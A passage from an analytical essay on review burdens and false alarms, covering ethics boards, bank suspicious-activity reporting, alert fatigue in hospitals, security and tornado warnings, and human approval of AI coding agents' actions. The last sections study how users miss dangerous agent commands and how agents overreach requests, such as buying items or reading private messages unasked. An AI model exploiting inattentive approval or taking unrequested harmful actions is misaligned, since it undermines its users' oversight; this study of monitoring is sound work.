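Researchers cause some of the delay themselves. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one study of quality improvement at 14 sites. The researchers at each site took 45 days on average to submit their application, and the boards then took 14 days to approve it. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions may have slowed the applicants down, in which case the rules also contributed to this part of the delay.

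#### Different verdicts on the same study

The study that Patel and colleagues followed also shows how much boards can disagree. Twelve boards gave it an expedited review, while two discussed it at a full meeting. Eleven sites required documented consent from participants and three did not. The boards were judging the same project, so differences in risk can explain little of this disagreement.

In *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, Silberman and Kahn (2011) reviewed 52 earlier studies and found that boards given identical plans sometimes asked for different changes, some of which conflicted. A researcher working at several hospitals could therefore satisfy one board by doing what another had forbidden.

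IFP cites this review as evidence that IRBs impose substantial burdens. Silberman and Kahn concluded more cautiously that a burden exists but that the evidence was too limited to estimate its size or guide reform. They made an exception for studies in which several local boards review the same plan.

More recent evidence supports that exception. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* cites a national study that lost an estimated six to eight months to multiple reviews. IFP describes INVESTED, a US flu vaccine trial in which some hospitals accepted a central board's decision. Those hospitals received approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days elsewhere. Yet some hospitals that had formally handed over the review still repeated parts of it.

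Review bodies can also repeat work that another agency has already done. At one institution, a committee took a median of 53 days to approve large commercial drug trials, longer than the other committees there. According to *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board performance*, the committee was repeating a scientific review of trials the Food and Drug Administration had already examined. It could not have changed the trial plans anyway, because the sponsors did not allow alterations. After the institution trained the committee's members and showed their chair the figures, the committee became as fast as the others.

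#### What boards discuss

Boards do not always spend long reviews on the greatest dangers, where the extra time might be worthwhile. Charles Lidz and colleagues observed 20 IRB panels at 10 large medical institutions as they reviewed 104 studies. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* reports that the panels consistently discussed the consent document and asked for changes to it in 88% of cases. But half of the reviews included no comparison of risks and benefits, and 21% of the reviews of studies with more than minimal risk did not cover ways to reduce it.

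Members may have considered some of these questions before the meeting and seen no need to raise them. Consent forms also matter, because Gelsinger had not received a full explanation of the risks. But a board that edits the form in nearly nine cases out of ten, while often not discussing the balance of risks and benefits, is probably using its time badly. Under the break-even rule, it incurs R without getting as much d as it could.

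#### A low-risk study that took two and a half years to approve

IFP describes a rare-disease study that used only samples already stored in a biobank. Such a study would normally qualify for exempt or expedited review, but the university discouraged the researchers from writing their own application and made them work through an employee who specialised in writing them. The first draft took six months, and approval took two and a half years in total.

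IFP blames bureaucratic hurdles and found no substantive ethical concern behind the delay. It doesn't identify the study, and it is campaigning for reform, so the board may have had reasons that IFP's account leaves out. The case is also extreme, but it shows that a study formally classed as low-risk can still wait years, because the classification does not limit how long the university takes over the steps before and around the review.

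### The defence of wide review

Jeffrey Cohen, a consultant to IRBs, told IRB Advisor that the White Paper took too narrow a view of what boards are for. Besides risk, a board should consider whether researchers treat people with respect and whether they exploit a particular group. A historian who hides the purpose of an interview might wrong the person interviewed without injuring them. If so, a low chance of injury isn't enough to show that a study needs no review.

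Cohen also argued that research in low-risk fields still causes harm, which is easy to overlook because it may be subtle or appear long afterwards. Someone who takes part in a study of family violence may feel well on the day and suffer later, when the researchers are no longer in touch. Cohen thought researchers were poor judges of such risks in their own work and needed someone more detached to review it.

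This defence doesn't require a full board for every study. Cohen accepted that an expedited review, or a check that the study is exempt, would often be enough. Marjorie Speers, who then led the organisation that accredits research protection programmes, thought that most work in some fields might fall outside the rules but objected to excluding a whole field. Edward Bruner, an anthropologist in the Illinois group, preferred a panel from the researcher's own department, which would understand the methods better. Both sides wanted someone to look at the work but disagreed about who that should be. A panel of colleagues may lack the detachment that Cohen had in mind.

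*Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards* (Hall, Feske and colleagues, 2020) provides the best numerical support for the defenders. It compared the level of review that 313 approved studies had received with the level that federal decision charts called for. Of 60 studies that boards had treated as exempt, 10 should have had IRB review, including 4 that needed a full board. Of the 140 studies that had gone to a full board, about 137 needed one according to the charts.

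These boards rarely engaged in mission creep in the sense of sending exempt studies to a full meeting. Letting studies through with too little review was a bigger problem, which counts against the White Paper's argument. But Hall and colleagues measured whether boards followed the federal categories, not whether the categories are sensible. Their figures also don't show that anyone was harmed in the 10 studies that escaped review.

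Evidence on the harms that IRBs prevent is scarce. Five years after the White Paper, Sieber said there was still no way to tell whether the boards protect people. Prevented harms usually leave no record, and because nearly all US medical research needs IRB approval, there are few similar unreviewed studies for comparison. Boards may also make research safer without changing an application, since a researcher who expects questions may drop a risky procedure before applying.

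Without that evidence, nobody knows d, the share of dangers a board catches. If a board catches every danger and a miss is as bad as 1,000 reviews, the threshold is 0.1%. If it catches only one danger in ten, the threshold is 1%, and a board that reviews everything above 0.1% is wasting much of its effort. Critics and defenders can each assume the value that suits them. Cohen, Speers and the White Paper all called for research to settle the matter.

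### How higher penalties make warnings less useful

Banks face a similar choice when they decide which transactions to report for possible money laundering. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models this choice mathematically to show how the threat of punishment can produce too many reports. Since 1996, US banks have had to file a report on any transaction they consider suspicious. The government can fine a bank that fails to report laundering, but it does not fine one that reports an innocent customer.

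In the model, a bank pays to monitor a transaction and receives an imperfect signal of whether it is laundering. The bank then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether a report exists and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. If it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. The bank therefore reports a transaction when

chance of laundering × chance that the government uncovers it × fine > cost of filing

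This has the same form as the break-even rule, but the loss is now the bank's fine rather than the harm to society. The government can raise the left-hand side as far as it likes without making any transaction more dangerous.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transactions involve laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time, for guilty and innocent customers alike. The bank will find 1,080 transactions suspicious, of which 90, or 8.3%, involve laundering. So do 10 of the 8,920 that look ordinary. If a report costs $100 to file and the government uncovers a tenth of unreported laundering, the bank will report only the suspicious transactions when the fine is $500,000 per case. Once the fine passes about $892,000, it gains by reporting the ordinary-looking ones too.

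If the bank reports everything, the government receives 10,000 reports, of which 1% concern laundering. Investigators with time to check 500 randomly chosen reports would find about 5 launderers, compared with about 42 if the bank were selective. They would also find about 5 if they had no reports and picked 500 transactions at random.

If fines are too low, however, the bank saves money by not monitoring. Takáts finds that moderate fines are best for society, as long as filing a report costs enough compared with monitoring. Very high fines are worse than none, because the bank pays for monitoring and reporting while the government learns nothing from either. In the model, fines should also fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government would then investigate harder, so the bank would be more likely to be fined, and the same fine would push it further towards reporting everything.

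Much of Takáts's argument depends on the assumption that a bank cannot convey in a report how suspicious it is. If banks could attach a trustworthy score to each report, investigators could start with the highest scores and the extra reports would do less damage. Takáts argues that banks cannot do this because a short form has no room for everything a bank knows, and no one can verify the bank's impression afterwards.

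#### Evidence from the United States and Italy

US data to 2004 fit the model. In 2002 FinCEN, the agency that collects the reports, levied $0.1 million in fines for failure to file. In 2004 it levied $35 million. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Yet prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained that institutions were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not they suspected anything.

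National totals over a few years can't show that the extra reports caused the decline. Prosecutors may have changed their priorities after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example. Evidence from Italy is more detailed but mixed. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not inspect. Inspected banks went on to file more reports, mainly when the supervisors had taken some action against them. Both high-quality and low-quality reports increased, contrary to Takáts's prediction. Gara and colleagues worked for the Bank of Italy and its financial intelligence unit, the two bodies that carry out the inspections.

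dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reached a less favourable conclusion from Italian data for 2009 to 2012. Italy had just told banks to use their own judgement of risk instead of fixed criteria, partly to reduce needless reports. False alarms probably increased instead. dalla Pellegrina and colleagues also concluded that misses fell, though they inferred this from their own model and did not observe it.

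The two Italian results may be compatible. An inspector who asks a bank why it did not report a particular transaction gives the bank a reason to examine its customers more carefully, while a general threat of punishment mainly gives it a reason to file reports. Italian supervisors used letters and meetings as well as fines, so the pressure on banks may have stayed below the level at which Takáts expects reports to lose their value.

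Takáts suggests lowering the fines, or exempting banks with a good reporting record from them for a set period. Takáts also proposes charging banks a fee for each report, so that a needless report is a burden on the bank as well as on investigators. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole without removing the incentive. Too high a fee would discourage reports that investigators need. An organisation that reviews uses of AI could create a similar incentive without fees by judging its reviewers on how long harmless projects wait as well as on the dangers they miss.

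## What repeated false alarms do to the people who answer them

In Takáts's model, needless reports do harm because investigators don't have time to read them all. They do further harm if they make investigators read the remaining reports less carefully. Hospitals and computer security teams call this alert fatigue, which means that people respond less to warnings after many earlier ones proved unimportant.

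People use the term for several different processes, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Process | When people should miss more | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention declines over a watch | Late in a long session, even if every earlier alarm was real | Breaks and shorter sessions |
| Habituation to a repeated signal | After many sightings of the same warning, whether or not it was right | Fewer warnings, or warnings that change in appearance |
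| Rational discounting | When most warnings from a source are wrong | Higher precision |
| The low-prevalence effect | When dangerous cases are rare, even if the person is rested and has had no false alarms | More dangerous cases among those that people review |

A nurse who silences a monitor at the end of a night shift may be tired, may barely notice the sound any more, or may know that its alarms are nearly always false. Rest would help with the tiredness, but it wouldn't reduce the number of false alarms.

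### Long sessions

The idea that attention fades during a long watch goes back to the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes and fewer aircraft after about 45. In a later experiment, Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported when it jumped two steps instead of one. They also did worse after half an hour. These results led to rules on breaks for people who screen cervical samples and airport baggage.

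*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found only four earlier studies of vigilance in people doing their real jobs. A wartime radar study found that performance declined over time, but a later radar study didn't. Airport screeners who could work for up to an hour spotted as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes. Norwegian radiologists detected slightly fewer cancers as a session went on.

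Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England, read by 360 experts. The experts read as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break, and the share of cancers they found did not fall measurably. As a session went on, they read faster, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% at the start to 3.2% by the 200th case. In part of the study, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders and both showed this pattern, so differences between the women can't explain it.

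This counts against the simplest version of Turan's argument, in which a reviewer is too tired to read the three-hundredth request. But the English experts chose their own pace and breaks, and someone answering an AI agent's requests often can't. The falling recall rate also suggests that the experts required stronger signs of cancer before recalling someone as the session went on. That did no measurable harm in England, but a similar shift may explain the small drop in detected cancers in Norway.

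### Familiar warnings

People can begin to habituate to warnings almost at once. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*). Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply on the second viewing and kept falling. The drop was much smaller for a warning that changed its appearance each time.

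In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed users for three weeks to see how they acted on permission warnings, which brain scans can't show. Users heeded the warnings much less as time passed. Those who saw warnings with a changing appearance also became less careful, but more slowly, and they still heeded most warnings at the end.

People who have learned to ignore ordinary notifications can carry the habit over to security warnings that resemble them, an effect that Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) studied in *The Fog of Warnings*. An organisation could therefore remove every false security warning and still have users who ignore the real ones, because the same screen also shows notifications about software updates and calendar invitations.

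Changing a warning's appearance helps only if people have stopped noticing it. Someone who reads the redesigned warning and remembers that the last fifty were wrong still has a good reason to dismiss it.

### Rare targets

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested whether rarity alone makes people miss things. Volunteers looked for tools among overlapping objects in pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. Each picture stayed up until the volunteer answered. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe explains in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that the team used volunteers because radiologists could not spend an afternoon reading the thousands of images such an experiment needs.

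Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often saw the target but had already pressed the wrong key. They repeated the test with 20 young adults and let half of them correct their previous answer. Allowing corrections removed most of the increase in misses. But the volunteers answered in under three seconds on average, while a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image and has less reason to press a key by reflex.

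Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) studied the question in a hospital in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory.

| Who searched | Misses when half the cases had a target | Misses when targets were rare |
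|---|---:|---:|
| Volunteers, 2005 | 7% | 30% (1% had a target) |
| Volunteers who could not correct answers | 10% | 31% (2% had a target) |
| Volunteers who could correct answers | 4% | 10% (2% had a target) |
| Radiologists | 12% | 30% (about 1% had a target) |

Seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers, so those seven were visible. But the clinic and laboratory results aren't directly comparable, because the radiologists knew in the laboratory that they were taking part in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that people should try harder when the patients appear to be real, which would narrow the gap between the two settings. That is plausible, but a radiologist at work also has interruptions and other duties.

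#### Why people miss them

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest review of these experiments, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professionals did not reliably differ from novices. The pooled average probably overstates the effect, because small studies tended to report the biggest effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked the necessary data.

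This reluctance is partly reasonable. An ambiguous shadow is more likely to be harmless when only one image in a hundred shows a cancer than when half do. A person who wants to make as few errors as possible should therefore demand stronger evidence as targets become rarer. But minimizing the number of errors treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and in cancer screening a miss is usually much worse.

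Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Their 60 participants searched for a letter T among Ls and regularly reported whether they had just been thinking about something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. If this holds outside the laboratory, rare targets and fading attention are less separate than the table of processes suggests, and making the work less monotonous is part of the remedy.

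#### Attempts to remove the effect

Many obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several: showing people which parts of the image they had not looked at, dividing the image in two, and making them wait before answering. The evidence on whether a second reader helps is mixed. Asking people to pick the item that most resembles the target did eliminate the effect, but it also made them pick an item in every harmless image. When researchers then asked whether that item was really a target, the effect returned.

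Effective remedies tend to make people expect more targets. Planted test cases can do this if they look like real targets. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, falsely told student volunteers that they were missing about 40% of cancers. The volunteers then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Stressing the medical importance of the task also reduced misses, but this may help working radiologists less, since they presumably know its importance already.

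Sorting cases before review raises the share of dangerous ones without deceiving anyone. In the example of 10,000 AI uses, the check flagged 1,008, of which 9 were dangerous. Volunteers who received no corrections missed 31% of targets when 2% of the pictures had one. A reviewer who missed the same share would find about 6 of the 9 dangerous uses. If a better check raised a tenth as many false alarms and still flagged the same 9 dangerous uses, about 8% of its flags would be correct. The same volunteers missed 19% of targets when 10% of the pictures had one, and at that rate the reviewer would find about 7. That is a modest gain, but the reviewer would also have about 900 fewer harmless cases to read.

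A higher overall share of dangerous cases may not help reviewers catch rare kinds of danger. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a mobile game in which players inspect luggage. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often sees privacy problems could likewise overlook a kind of danger that turns up once a year.

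### Drug alerts in hospitals

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn that it interacts badly with another drug or that the patient is allergic to it. The doctor can usually override the warning. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) gives override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026) counted 850,672 medication alerts in one year, and clinicians overrode 98% of them.

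An override can be correct, so these figures don't prove that clinicians ignore warnings that matter, although they are often taken as proof. In one hospital described in the 2025 review, each admission produced an average of 48 alerts, and 92% of the alerts proved clinically insignificant. Clinicians there could have overridden 92% of alerts without making a mistake, but if they had overridden 98%, they would have dismissed at least three-quarters of the significant ones. To find out whether clinicians are ignoring important warnings, a hospital has to review the overridden alerts as well as count them.

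Some alerts are wrong because of how they were designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert meant for emergency staff that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record. An allergy alert may also be out of date. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) looked for patients who had already received the drug that set off the alert. If they had tolerated it, the alert was probably false and the doctor probably right to dismiss it.

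A clinician who overrides an alert may still act on it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those cases, they selected a reason such as repeating the measurement, reviewing the chart or talking to the patient. Some may have picked a reason just to close the window, but repeating a blood pressure reading before changing a prescription is good practice.

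#### Habit or judgement

A hospital study, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), found large differences in how clinicians responded to different levels of alert. If they had simply become used to alerts, we would expect them to dismiss important and unimportant ones alike.

| Level of alert | Alerts | Share that stopped the prescription |
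|---|---:|---:|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

Staff did not dismiss every alert. But mandatory alerts may be harder to bypass, so the difference may not reflect judgement alone. Mandatory alerts were also the rarest, which would have slowed habituation.

A genetic alert provides a better test because it is designed to appear for a specific reason. Some patients carry a gene variant that makes them break down certain painkillers slowly. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts about these patients, or 63%. The acceptance rate was 60% in both 2020 and 2024, with no sign that clinicians were growing indifferent. They accepted only 40% of alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, perhaps because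 the patient had come to no harm. That lower rate looks more like a judgement about the particular patient than a habit of dismissing alerts.

The number of alerts still seems to matter. The 2025 review cites research in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert when a patient's visit produced more of them. Sicker patients take more drugs and therefore set off more alerts, including irrelevant ones, so some of this loss of attention may again be sensible. But clinicians have to read an alert to judge it, and they have little time to do so when each admission produces 48.

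### Alerts about computer intrusions

Analysts in a security operations centre watch an organisation's computers for signs of intruders and decide which alerts from detection software to investigate. Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed and interviewed such analysts for a 2022 study and heard many complaints about false alarms. Most of the alarms that analysts called false had correctly detected something unusual, but it had an innocent explanation, such as an administrator running a scan. More sensitive software would not help, because analysts need to know the organisation to dismiss such alerts safely.

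The 2013 breach at the retailer Target shows the harm that wrongly dismissing an alarm can do. Intruders stole about 40 million payment card numbers. Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee concluded in 2014 that Target appeared to have missed several chances to stop the theft, including automated warnings that the intruders were installing malicious software. Target said its security team had looked at the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up.

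If that account is right, the team noticed the alert but judged it unimportant, so a more prominent warning might not have helped. The case doesn't show that earlier false alarms caused the misjudgement. It is also well known because of how it ended, and the thousands of alerts that security teams correctly dismiss get no such attention.

### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings provide evidence from outside the workplace. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that US tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows, had been higher. An increase of one standard deviation in this ratio, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

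Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms cause about as many casualties as longer notice prevents. The weather service therefore couldn't expect to save lives just by warning more readily.

By contrast, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of residents in the south-eastern United States, found that the false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter or other protective action. Residents didn't know the ratio and thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to protect themselves.

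People answering a survey may describe what they think they should do. Simmons and Sutter used death counts, which don't depend on anyone's memory, but they did not observe how the victims responded to the warning. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. Lim and colleagues raise a problem for rational discounting, because people can't deliberately discount a source by an error rate they don't know, though they could still react to a few false alarms they remember. On this evidence, false alarms may well increase deaths, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

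Forecasters have tried to reduce false alarms in case they make people less likely to respond to warnings. The National Weather Service's *Reduced Tornado Warning False Alarm Rate by 31% Since April 2011* describes such a cut by its office in Birmingham, Alabama. By 2017, forecasters were also missing more tornadoes and giving people less time to take cover, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Reducing false alarms saves lives overall only if the public's better response to the remaining warnings outweighs the harm from missed ones.

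### Committees

Most of these people decided within seconds or minutes, usually alone. A committee that reviews AI uses may have weeks, and its members can ask questions, reread a file and correct one another. The slips of the finger that Fleck and Mitroff found should hardly affect it. Fading attention is probably a smaller problem too, except late in a long meeting.

Habituation and discounting are more likely to carry over to committees, because members see the same material many times. If every application contains the same paragraph about privacy safeguards, members may stop reading it. That will usually do no harm, but they will also skip the paragraph when it describes a safeguard the system doesn't have.

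The effect of rarity on a committee is harder to predict and may even be the opposite. Caruso and colleagues contrast searches for rare targets with experiments led by psychologist David Levari, in which people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. As examples of one category became rarer, people expanded it to include milder ones. In one experiment, participants judged research proposals as an ethics board would. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

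A committee that seldom learns what happened to the projects it approved is in a similar position. After a run of harmless applications, it may start to find danger in smaller and smaller details, which would be another cause of mission creep. The experiment used volunteers and short descriptions, so it can't show how strong this tendency is among experienced members with written criteria. Hall and colleagues found that boards gave some studies too little review, which suggests that real committees make both kinds of error.

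Feedback would probably reduce the stretching of categories, but it can make people more reluctant to report a rare danger. Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect when people learned the result after every answer, because nearly every result confirmed that nothing was there. A committee that hears only that its approved projects went well could become complacent in the same way. It would learn more if it also heard about the dangers it missed and the harmless projects it delayed.

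## Approval prompts for AI agents and the limits of a reviewer's attention

Unlike a committee, which can return to a file next week, a programmer who supervises an AI coding agent usually has a few seconds to judge each request. The programmer is also trying to get other work done and may face another request a moment later.

### How a coding agent asks permission

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why a booking website shows the wrong prices. The agent picks one action at a time, and the software around it checks each action against a set of rules. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read and search files without asking, but it needs the programmer's approval for most actions that change a file, run a command or use the network.

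Anthropic's documentation describes several other modes.

| Mode | What happens without a request to the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | The agent reads and searches files |
| Accept edits | The agent also changes, moves and deletes files in the project folder |
| Plan | The agent explores the project and writes a plan, but leaves the code alone until the user approves the plan |
| Auto | A second AI model checks actions in the user's place and blocks risky ones |
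| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything runs unchecked |

New interactive sessions now start in auto mode unless the user or employer chooses another.

Other companies' agents also rely on approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval during a task. A single instruction, such as one to reorganise the code that handles logins, could produce dozens of requests. Users can't always choose which actions they want to approve. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found no way for users to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, let users turn automated review on or off only for all tools at once.

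### Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands

Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic ran the experiment mentioned earlier, which put one clearly dangerous command into each of 1,053 paid testers' coding sessions. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Only the text of the approval request changed, so the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also tested its automated check on the same commands.

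The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If Anthropic had required approval from both the tester and the check, it would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than with the check alone. The testers caught only about 5% of the commands that the check missed, although people are often proposed as a backstop for automated systems.

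The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more requests. Fading attention, habituation and rational discounting would all produce such a decline, and the figures can't distinguish between them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people.

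Testers' low detection rate at the start matters more than its later decline. Even those who had answered few requests caught only about 17% of dangerous commands, so rest could at best restore them to that rate.

#### How far the result applies to real users

Paid testers have less to lose than people working on their own projects, and they may want to finish quickly. Knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful, or more eager to complete the coding task. Anthropic describes no comparison group of people who worked on their own projects or saw only a few requests, so the experiment can't separate the effect of low stakes from the effect of repeated prompts.

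The commands may have been easier to spot than many real dangers. Agents often cause harm through actions that look like sensible steps towards the user's goal, such as deleting old code branches after a request to tidy up. Someone who approves an obviously dangerous command would probably approve many of these actions too.

Anthropic's data from real sessions support the same conclusion, though less strongly. The company had an AI model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These users had something to lose, which answers one objection to the experiment. But they chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may do riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions from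 accounts that had agreed to share data.

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe. But Willison also pointed to the 11% of commands that the check allowed, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. For example, an agent without access to a company's customer records can't leak them, even if its user is too tired to review its requests carefully.

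### Why users reject plans more often than single actions

Users of Claude Code reject about 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. This suggests that the same people can be critical when given something they can judge. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language, and users usually see it before they have answered dozens of other questions.

However, the 39% doesn't measure how often users detect danger. A user who selects "keep planning" can tell the agent what to change, and may just want a simpler design or a different programming library. Plans also probably deserve rejection more often than single commands, since most commands are routine.

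Users who reject 3% of requests may still be paying some attention. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, they refuse about 30 requests for each dangerous one they receive. The experiment's testers refused the planted commands about four and a half times as often as ordinary users refuse ordinary requests. This comparison is rough because the two groups differ, but it suggests that testers noticed something in a minority of cases.

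Reviewing a plan can't replace every later check. A plan to "clean up the database" may leave out the command that deletes a table. The first option Claude Code offers for approving a plan usually switches the session to auto mode, so whether an unexpected command runs would then depend on the automated check. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, even experienced developers sometimes treat a plan as an accurate account of what the agent will do.

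### What developers say about their own habits

Developers' reports are less alarming than Anthropic's experiment, but they still describe a lot of cursory approval. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default (respondents could select more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful review defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

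About 77% of these people said they look more closely when an agent wants to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to save attention, provided that the prompt makes the risk visible. A user who reads carefully only when a command looks dangerous will miss a dangerous one that looks routine. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 incident reports.

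Developers who review code carefully don't always review their agents' actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reviewing code can't fully make up for approving actions without close review, because an agent that reads a file of passwords may leave no trace of it in the finished code.

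Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely either. Of those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers who give agents more freedom may hear about more problems, and the survey found that they also approve more actions without close review, so learning about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. But the gap is evidence against the idea that more warnings about risk will be enough to make people read the prompts.

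Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files. These developers may just be more careful, so the survey can't show that giving everyone such comparisons would reduce these approvals.

### When people see the action and still approve it

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people did far better than Anthropic's testers. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an imaginary assistant through one day of emails and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks, and the other 7, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

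| Who decided | Average prompts per person | Share of overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| The participant approved every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| An AI model approved some actions and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 54% |
| The participant set rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

The AI model cut the number of prompts by almost half and still sent every overreaching action to the participant. As a result, 70% of the prompts in that group concerned overreach, compared with 39% when participants saw every prompt. Research on rare targets suggests that people detect targets better when they are more common, but these participants blocked slightly less overreach, a difference that could be chance. Reducing the number of prompts seems to help little when people start with only 18.

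Attention probably wasn't the main limit in this study. Of the 34 participants who approved every action themselves, 30 allowed the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight, while only 7 allowed it to post publicly that they were travelling. Many seem to have read about the unrequested call and liked the idea. Yan counts their approval as a failure to block overreach, but a user could reasonably consider the call good service.

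Participants who set rules in advance could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision to a moment when the person may be less inclined to say no, even though it feels cautious.

Yan's 60% and Anthropic's 13.6% measure different things. Yan's participants faced many questionable actions in a short session, while Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command in a stream of ordinary ones. The second task is closer to supervising a coding agent all day.

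### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

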